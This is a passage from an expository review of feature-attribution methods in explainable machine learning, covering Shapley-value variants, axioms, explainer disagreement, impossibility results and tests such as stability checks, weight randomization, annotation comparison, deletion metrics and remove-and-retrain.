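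Their broader argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, so measuring an input's effect means setting that input and leaving the others unchanged. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. They think the marginal averages should have been the justification too, and that people who tried to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately were making it worse.

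Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the trained model did not use seven of them. Conditional Shapley values still gave those seven nonzero scores. When every value in a patient's record is unique, any one value identifies the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but then the scores depend on what counts as nearby.

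In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They recommend the marginal version, which is true to the model, for finding out how a particular model behaves. The conditional version, which is true to the data, may be preferable when the model is used to learn about the world. They support each claim with an experiment.

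For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site to predict who would default. They took each applicant's features in order of Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value has a simple form:

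$$\phi_j = \beta_j(x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient and $\mu_j$ the average. That is exactly how much the model's output changes when feature $j$ moves to its average, so the marginal ranking could hardly have lost.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. That is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next. But the 40 genes determined the simulated drug response, and the model didn't necessarily use all of them, so the result doesn't show that conditional scores are more faithful to the model.

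Conditional attribution can credit a feature the model doesn't use, which can help or mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without BMI, and BMI still received credit because it was correlated with features such as waist measurement. They suggest that this could reveal a model that depends on a forbidden feature through substitutes. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the forbidden feature directly. Both points are right, and the auditor needs to know whether a score came from conditional attribution or another version.

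The marginal version has the stronger case on faithfulness, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most uses of explainable AI. Its drawback is that it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur in reality. Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice of how to turn a model into a game "a source of controversy".

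### What the axioms settle

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that they do have a definition, and a proof that no other will do. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out, the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a payoff among a finite set of players that satisfies four axioms:

- Dummy: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
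- Anonymity: a player's share doesn't depend on the player's name.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total payoff.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, so are each player's shares.

The parcel example shows how the proof works. With a baseline of zero, the game is the sum of two smaller games. The first pays 2 dollars whenever weight is present, and the second pays 1 dollar whenever height and side are both present. In the first game, dummy and efficiency give weight the whole payoff. In the second, weight gets nothing, and height and side are interchangeable, so anonymity and efficiency give them half each. By linearity, the total is (2, 1/2, 1/2). Every game is a weighted sum of simple games like these, so the same steps determine the shares in any game.

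This answers the complaint that importance is undefined, because anyone who accepts the game and the axioms has a single correct attribution. But the game contains only the prices for different sets of present features. Height times side squared and height times side produce the same game for this parcel, so the Shapley value can't reflect the exponent. The game also depends on the baseline. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that SHAP is unique once a "simplification function" is chosen, which is the rule for turning a list of present features into an input for the model.

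Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of Shapley values in use leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes too far, since the result does determine the answer once someone has chosen a game. Their own solution is to state the axioms for the model instead of the game. Shapley values with a fixed baseline and integrated gradients both satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry, and neither changes if someone converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. One further axiom separates them:

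- Demand monotonicity singles out the Shapley value. If the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its score.
- Proportionality singles out integrated gradients. If the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the feature values.

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients attribute 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Proportionality seems fair if the features are dollars that two investors put into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use proportionality in one of their proofs but acknowledge that it makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models.

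*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) recounts that a Shapley method also met the conditions originally used to justify integrated gradients. The inventors of integrated gradients set the Shapley method aside because it took too much computation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the uniqueness claims for integrated gradients with several different sets of axioms, but they still think a single best method is unlikely to exist. Economists have proved that no cost-sharing method satisfies every desirable property, and the same may be true of attribution methods.

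### Explainers as local approximations

Han and colleagues extend the idea behind LIME by showing that eight popular explainers all fit a linear model in some neighbourhood of the instance. The explainers differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit. The gradient uses points extremely close to the instance. Integrated gradients use scaled-down copies of it. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion use copies with some features switched off, and each weights those copies differently.

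In the parcel example, if the side grows by a tenth of a foot, the true price is 3.21 dollars. A linear model built from the gradient predicts 3.20, and one with the Shapley scores as coefficients predicts 3.05. For the empty baseline, the Shapley model correctly predicts zero, while the gradient model predicts a price of −2 dollars. No linear model could be correct for all inputs, because the formula contains a product.

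Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models, and let $\ell$ be a valid loss, which for them means one whose average over a neighbourhood is zero exactly when the two models agree throughout it. The distance between $f$ and the class is the worst error of the best simple model:

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,0,x).$$

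If an explanation has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its maximum loss is at least the distance $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. If $f$ is in the class $\mathcal{G}$, this distance is zero and the lower bound is trivial.

This result means that no explanation is "best" until someone specifies which neighbourhood matters. It doesn't show that an explanation fails where the user needs it, because the neighbourhood where it fails may be one that nobody cares about.

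The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics, and for 100 test cases they altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest. If the explainer is good, this should change the output little. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when the features were replaced with zero. When random noise was added instead, the best were the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the instance.

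They recommend choosing an explainer that exactly recovers any model that is already simple enough. With continuous features, this favours gradients, which return a linear model's coefficients. But it also favours the answer "2 dollars per pound" over "6 dollars for the weight", and a customer disputing a bill might well want the second.

### How often explainers disagree

Much of the evidence on how often explainers disagree in practice is several years old. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one explainer to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different explainers weren't comparable.

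Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement in those terms. They applied six explainers to models trained on four datasets: records of criminal defendants, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. The results varied a lot:

- For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in somewhat opposite orders for several defendants, with a correlation below zero.
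- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the top 11 words. In most pairs, fewer than a tenth of these were in the same position on both lists.
- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over single pixels.

Some of the measures are less informative than they sound. The defendants' records have seven features, and Krishna and colleagues calculated the fraction of the top five features that two explainers shared. Two lists of five from seven must share at least three, so this measure can't fall below 0.6 however much the explainers disagree.

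On the defendants' records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This would be expected if the first pair measures the rate per pound and the second measures what the weight added to the bill. Krishna and colleagues suggest that on complex models, explainers may be producing "differently false explanations". That may be true, but the parcel example shows that explainers can disagree when none of them has made a mistake, so the amount of disagreement is weak evidence of how many are wrong.

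People who use explainers seem to have no good way to resolve this. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 68 per cent of the responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which to rely on, most participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite explainer, or didn't know. They picked Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

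These models are small and old by current standards, and the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. Explainers still disagree, as they did on the diabetic patient that Rawal and colleagues described in 2025, but we can't tell from one patient how often this happens. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still cites Krishna and colleagues for the scale of the problem.

### Asking a more precise question

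Many people who consult an attribution want to know what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be useless for such questions.

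Their theorem covers explainers that are complete, so that their scores add up, and linear. Linear has a narrower meaning here than usual: if the model is additive, each feature's score must equal the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. Now take an instance, a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$, and suppose the user wants to distinguish two ways in which the output might vary as the feature moves within $\delta$ of its present value. The output might rise, for example, or it might fall. The theorem needs two more conditions:

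- The feature can take values in an interval that extends beyond this neighbourhood on both sides, and the baseline puts some probability on the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood.
- For each of the two behaviours, the class of possible models includes every function that follows it inside the neighbourhood, whatever the other features are, and continues outside as a linear function in two pieces. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

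Then any rule for guessing the behaviour from the attribution alone satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The rule's specificity is its worst-case chance of being right when one behaviour is true, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the other is true. Tossing a coin already achieves equality, so no rule can do better than guessing.

For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model in the class that has both. This is possible because the score also depends on what the model does further away, near the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's flat curve is a small example. They used it to argue against the gradient, which gives zero where integrated gradients give 1. But zero is the better answer for someone asking whether a slightly higher value would help.

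A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that people draw these conclusions anyway. They cite Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for a cancer trial had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores in the worst case over a rich class of models. It does not prove that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, since SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity. Assumptions about the model can restore some of the information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations reveal nothing about an unrestricted function but become informative if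 the user already knows that the function is robust or simple.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models of the form $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline data average zero and have a mean square between 1/2 and 1, the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. Their proposition omits the zero-average condition, but the result depends on it. With a single baseline of 0.9, the sign is wrong for only about 1 per cent of the models.

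Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and explained 20 predictions from each network. To test whether raising a feature would raise the output, they ran the network at 20 values spread over a tenth of the feature's range on either side. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every explainer was close to chance.

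Bilodeau and colleagues could grade the explainers in these experiments against a ground truth because they had asked a specific question about the model and could answer it by running the model. They suggest that users should often do the same instead of computing an attribution. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a given size on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this wouldn't work for a whole photograph.

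The courier's customer can calculate by hand how changing the parcel would affect the price. Halving the height would save 50 cents, and halving the side would save 75 cents. Halving both would save 87.5 cents rather than 1.25 dollars, because the two dimensions interact. These answers are exact, and the customer doesn't need to decide how much of the original dollar belonged to the height to get them.

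## When an explanation fails a test, is the explanation or the model at fault?

The courier's customer can do without an attribution, but many people already have one for a neural network and want to know whether to trust it. They have no correct scores to compare it with, so every test has to assume something instead. Akhavan Rahnama sorts the tests that researchers use by these assumptions, and for most of them he finds a second possible reason for a bad score:

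| Kind of test | Assumption in place of ground truth | Other possible reason for a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: removing features | Removing an important feature changes the output a lot | The model behaves oddly on the altered input |
| Robustness: adding noise | Similar inputs have similar explanations | The model treats similar inputs differently |
| Synthetic data | The model learned the rule that generated the data | It learned a different rule |
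| Interpretable models | An explainer should match scores read off a simple model | None, in his view |
| Model randomization | Scrambling a model should change its explanations | The scrambled model works much as before |
| Human judgement | A good explanation resembles human reasoning, or lets people predict the output | The model reasons differently, or the people misunderstand it |

He counts the two kinds of robustness test as one category, which makes five categories in total. When an explainer scores badly, we don't know whether to blame the explainer or the model. He calls this difficulty, shown in the last column, the blame problem. He argues that only the tests on interpretable models avoid it, because the correct scores there come from the model itself.

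The logic is simple. Let $E$ be the claim that the explanation is correct and $A$ the test's assumption. The test predicts a good score if both are true, so a bad score shows only that

$$\neg(E \wedge A),$$

which means that at least one of them is false.

How much this matters depends on how sure we are of the assumption $A$. Suppose we give the explanation a 50 per cent chance of being correct, independently of $A$, and the test fails whenever either the explanation or $A$ is false. If we are 90 per cent sure of $A$, a failure should lower our confidence in the explanation to about 9 per cent. If we are only 50 per cent sure of $A$, our confidence should fall to about 33 per cent. A test can therefore be informative despite the blame problem if we have a good argument for its assumption.

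### Can a model be wrong about its own output?

Akhavan Rahnama's main example is a photograph that a network classifies as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. He supposes that LIME correctly gives high scores to the patches covering the bird's body. When a removal test blanks out those patches, the network still predicts a bird, so LIME scores poorly. He blames the network because it acted as an "inaccurate oracle".

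The network can be wrong about what a photograph shows, but that doesn't make the test result wrong, because the test measures the network's output. Whatever the network returns for the altered photograph is its output, so the test shows whether the network still classifies the photograph as a bird with those patches blanked out.

The test assumes that the network's response to the altered photograph shows what it relied on for the original prediction, and that assumption may be wrong. The network may have relied on the body at first, then used the branch or the outline of the blanked-out area once the body was gone. Or the altered photograph may be so unlike the training images that the network's response to it has little to do with how it treats ordinary ones.

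### Stability tests

A stability test changes the instance slightly and checks how much the attribution changes. The version that Akhavan Rahnama gives is a local Lipschitz estimate:

$$L(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2}{\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2}.$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the instance, and a low value means the explainer is stable. Sarpong and Commey describe a related measure, max-sensitivity, which takes the largest change in the attribution without dividing by the distance.

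An accurate explainer can fail a stability test, which requires similar explanations for similar inputs, if the model treats similar inputs very differently. Two nearly identical loan applicants would be puzzled to get very different explanations, but both explanations could be correct. Suppose the model returns 0.9 for incomes of at least $30,000 and 0.2 for lower ones. Compared with a baseline income of $20,000, income contributes nothing for an applicant earning $29,900 and 0.7 for one earning $30,100. An explainer that gave income 0.35 in both cases would be perfectly stable but wrong about both applicants.

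Any explainer that satisfies completeness with a fixed baseline has this problem. Its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so they have to change when the output does. With $d$ features, it follows that

$$L(x) \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \max_{\tilde{x} \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \frac{|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})|}{\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2}.$$

These explainers must score worse the steeper the model is near the instance. For example, Akhavan Rahnama describes an instance so close to a decision boundary that a little noise moves some copies across it. He says the model is at fault for changing so abruptly. But if a lender has a strict income cut-off, the model may be supposed to change abruptly there. He also points out that nobody has established how much instability is too much.

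One response is to compare only inputs that get the same prediction. Ju and colleagues think this is far too weak, because with two classes even a model that reasoned at random would give two inputs the same label half the time. They discuss ExplainFooler, an attack that replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms without changing the prediction. It changed fewer than 10 per cent of the words on average, and the rank correlation between the old and new attributions fell by more than 20 per cent. ExplainFooler's creators concluded that LIME and integrated gradients are fragile, but the model may have started relying on different words.

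Ju and colleagues showed that this can happen by building a film-review classifier in two stages. The first stage selects a fifth of the words and the second sees only those, so it is known which words reached the final decision. They replaced 10 per cent of the words in each review with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that changed the selection but not the verdict. For 32 per cent of the reviews, they found a version whose selected words had no overlap with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20 per cent of the words, this rose to just over half.

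These are worst cases from a deliberate search, and most classifiers aren't built this way. But attacks on explainers are also found by searching for worst cases, so the objection applies to them. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist such attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter comparison, which counts two inputs as similar only if the model's raw score for the predicted class is also similar. They train a small image generator for each instance to produce such inputs. They tested the method on pairs of networks, each with one well trained and one badly trained. On chest X-rays, an older stability measure ranked the explainer Guided Backpropagation third for a network with 94.5 per cent accuracy and last for one with 76.5 per cent. The new measure ranked the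 explainers in the same order for both networks. They take this as a sign that it measures the explainers and not the networks.

This is an improvement, but similar outputs don't guarantee similar reasoning either. Suppose a model returns the lower of two ratings, one for income and one for savings. An applicant with 0.50 for income and 0.51 for savings gets 0.50 because of income. If we swap the two ratings, the output is still 0.50, but now savings determine it, so the gradient correctly changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Kiourti and colleagues also allowed the raw scores in their examples to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150. In their results, SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but did worst on a removal test of faithfulness.

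Stability tests work better when we know the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If LIME gives two different attributions for the same instance and the same model, the difference must come from LIME's random sampling. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes a test that shifts the inputs while keeping the model's behaviour the same by design. If an explainer's scores change in that test, the model isn't at fault, although the explainer may only need a baseline that shifts with the data.

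### Resetting the model's weights

If someone destroys everything a network has learned, explanations of its predictions should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea to test explainers for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one experiment, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, either cumulatively from the output layer to the input layer or in only one layer at a time. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though it did no better than guessing on new images.

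The results were mixed:

- Plain gradients changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer.
- Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, barely changed when they reset the weights. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its scores by those of Grad-CAM.
- Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a split result. If one ignored the signs of the scores, the ranking of the pixels stayed similar. If one kept the signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had been reset.

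The maps that changed least looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Edge maps seem plausible as explanations because they trace the outlines of objects, and people expect a classifier to rely on those parts of the image.

The black baseline partly explains the third result. Both methods give every black pixel zero with this baseline, so the shape of a white digit on a black background shows up even for a random network. Those zeros are correct by the methods' definition, but they contain no information about what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey's table of results lists integrated gradients as simply passing both tests and omits the dependence on signs.

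Akhavan Rahnama objects that deep networks can memorise random labels and learn accurately from corrupted ones, so a randomized model may still work and its explanations may rightly stay the same. But the studies he cites are about networks trained on bad labels, and a network whose weights have all been replaced with random numbers retains nothing from training. His objection would fit the label-shuffling experiment better, but he doesn't mention it, and Adebayo and colleagues deliberately made the network memorise the labels in that experiment. He also overstates how many explainers failed when he writes that most gave similar explanations before and after randomization.

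Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make a better version of his objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, where they point out that a partly reset network keeps much of its old behaviour. Write the network as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the upper layers that the test resets. If $h$ ignores the grass in a photograph, then $f$ ignores it too, whatever happens to $g$. A faithful explanation should therefore give the grass a score near zero both before and after the reset.

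Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a single neuron with random weights that receives two groups of signals, equal in number, with the signals in one group at least ten times as large as those in the other. They prove that when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. In ResNet-34, a network with skip connections that carry signals around a layer, resetting a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones. The model had changed only a little, so an explanation that changed completely would have misdescribed it.

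The test can also reward bad explainers. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by their structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If an explainer returns random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is very low and the explainer passes easily. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps explain why they did so well. On a removal test with 1,000 images, Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. They admit that removal tests also have problems, so this result doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is more faithful. They recommend using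 randomization only to check whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, not to rank the explainers that pass.

The choice of images matters too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tasks confounded the results. If a picture contains only one prominent object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. They made images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. On tasks of this kind, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so Guided Backpropagation isn't always as insensitive to the model as the 2018 results suggested.

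Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the randomization test. One averages the results over noisy copies of the input. The other replaces the comparison of maps with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after the model is fully randomized. This should catch an explainer that returns noise, because its maps were already complex before randomization. But the correct explanation of a random network isn't always complex. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the output of a fully randomized ResNet-50 no longer depended on which patches of an image were present, so LIME and Kernel SHAP gave every patch the same score. Those equal scores are correct for that network, and they form about the simplest map possible.

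Researchers still use the randomization test, but its result can depend on how they measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. After randomization, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure. But the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, which looks like a pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism by Binder and colleagues but keeps the test as an extra diagnostic. One of its own explainers hardly responded when the researchers reset the last three layers of a network. In this case, they traced the fault to exploding gradients in the explainer's own calculation.

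Resetting all of a network's weights to random values can show that an explainer ignores the model. If the explainer returns the same map, signs included, before and after the reset on many images, the map can't contain information about what the network learned. The explainer is then at fault, whatever defects the network has, and Adebayo and colleagues are right that it is no use for debugging. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for correctness. An explainer that returned new random noise each time would pass the test because its maps would differ after the reset, but they would contain no information about the network.

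### Human annotations as an answer key

Many tests use people's judgements as the standard. One paper that Ju and colleagues discuss compares explanations of a restaurant review containing the words "used to be my favorite". It favours its own method because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, as a human reader would. Other researchers compare explanations with human judgements on a larger scale, using texts in which annotators have labelled the sentiment of each word or marked the passages that justify an answer.

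This assumes that the model reasons as the annotators do. Ju and colleagues tested that assumption on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exercises, each with a document, a question and four possible answers. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to choose the answer, and it was right 65.7 per cent of the time. Then they deleted the questions and ran the same model again.

With the question removed, the model kept its original answer on 64.0 per cent of the items. It did so on 68.4 per cent of the items it had first answered correctly and 55.4 per cent of the rest. A model that guessed without the question would have kept its answer only about a quarter of the time. In most of the unchanged cases, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1. A faithful explanation of many of these predictions might give the question very little weight, even though an annotator would mark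 it as essential.

As with the bird, the model may have used the question when it was there, then reached the same answer from the document and options alone when it was removed, so the experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the question. BERT is also small and old by current standards, so the 64 per cent figure may not apply to newer models. Still, one such model is enough to show that good accuracy doesn't guarantee humanlike reasoning.

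Agreement with annotations is weak evidence too. Ju and colleagues give it some weight because most explainers never see the annotations, so any resemblance presumably comes from the model. But an edge detector can pick out the same outlines as a person without using a model at all.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey report that explainers with good scores on tests of the model's behaviour often miss the words that annotators marked as evidence. The explainers may be wrong, or the model may have used other words. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scores explanations by how well they locate objects, and its results are open to the same doubt because a larger model may make more use of the background, such as the leaf behind the butterfly.

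Annotations are a good standard for plausibility, and they can also suggest where to look for defects in a model. If an explainer gives the question almost no weight, either the explainer has missed something or the model is answering without using the question. The annotations can't distinguish these cases, but we can delete the question and see whether the answer changes.

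## What does removing features and watching the prediction show?

A removal test with one feature might delete the question from a reading exercise to see whether the answer changes. To grade a whole attribution, researchers remove features in order of their scores, starting with the highest. If the attribution is right about which features mattered, the output should fall quickly. Researchers call this test deletion. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) calls it the most widely known metric for attributions and credits it to a 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues. *Unifying VXAI* counts 75 publications that proposed some version of it, more than for any other kind of test except comparison with datasets that supply an answer.

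### Deletion, preservation and prediction gaps

A deletion test goes like this:

1. Rank the features by their scores, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline and run the model again. In a text, simply delete the word.
3. Do the same with the top two features, then the top three, until none are left.
4. Average the drops in the output.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write the result as

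$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the instance without its $k$ highest-ranked features. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher is better. Language researchers call the same quantity comprehensiveness. Others report the area under the curve, for which lower is better.

Preservation starts with every feature absent and restores them from the top of the ranking. With $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ for the input that contains only the $k$ highest-ranked features, the score is

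$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\big[f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(k)})\big].$$

Lower values are better, because a good ranking should restore the output quickly. The image version is usually called insertion.

The loan model returned 0.90 for the applicant, 0.55 with the current form, 0.80 with an average income and 0.50 with both. The two possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | AOPC | Outputs during preservation | Sufficiency |
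|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form first | 0.90, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Income first | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.25 |

The ranking with the form first does better on both tests than the swapped attribution that the bank would have liked, even though the swapped one passed the completeness check. However, the tests use only the order of the features, so they can't distinguish the Shapley scores of 0.075 and 0.325 from scores of 0.01 and 0.39.

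Deletion and preservation can favor different rankings of the features. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a movie "great, superb and beautiful". Deleting any one of these words changes the prediction little, because the other two remain, while restoring just one might bring the prediction all the way back. For a linear model, however, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the best ranking for deletion is also the best for preservation.

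*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for a single explainer that scores the squares of a grid laid over an image. As the grid got finer, the area under the deletion curve improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while the area under the insertion curve worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The researchers prefer deletion, the test on which their explainer does best.

Prediction gaps use random noise instead of a baseline. Rawal and colleagues describe two of them, PGI for important features and PGU for unimportant ones:

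$$\text{PGI}_n = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big|f(x) - f(x + \delta_{\text{top }n})\big|, \qquad \text{PGU}_n = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big|f(x) - f(x + \delta_{\text{bottom }n})\big|.$$

Here $\delta$ is noise that the test adds only to the $n$ highest-ranked or $n$ lowest-ranked features. A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

The results depend on the amount of noise. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and ignores $x_2$. For the instance (2, 2), an attribution that puts $x_2$ first has a PGI of zero, as it should. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, $x_1$ turns negative only about three times in 100,000, so the correct attribution, which puts $x_1$ first, almost always gets zero as well. With a standard deviation of 2, the correct attribution gets 0.16. More noise separates the two attributions, but it also produces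 more inputs unlike any in the data. Rawal and colleagues point out that choosing the right amount requires knowing roughly what the correct explanation looks like.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with half its pixels greyed out is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images the model was trained on. If the prediction changes sharply, the grey pixels may have replaced something important, or the model may perform poorly on images with grey pixels.

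Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network classified 76.68 per cent of the clean test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

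Their solution was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. They rated an explainer higher when the new network's accuracy was lower. They also compared the explainers with a random ranking and an edge detector.

The best-known explainers (the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation) all did worse than the random ranking on three datasets, at every level of removal from 10 to 90 per cent. They also did no better than the edge detector, and SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance. Without retraining, the basic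 explainers had all seemed to work, because accuracy fell steeply whichever pixels were removed first.

### Retraining produces a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. They hope to detect such redundancy by testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed.

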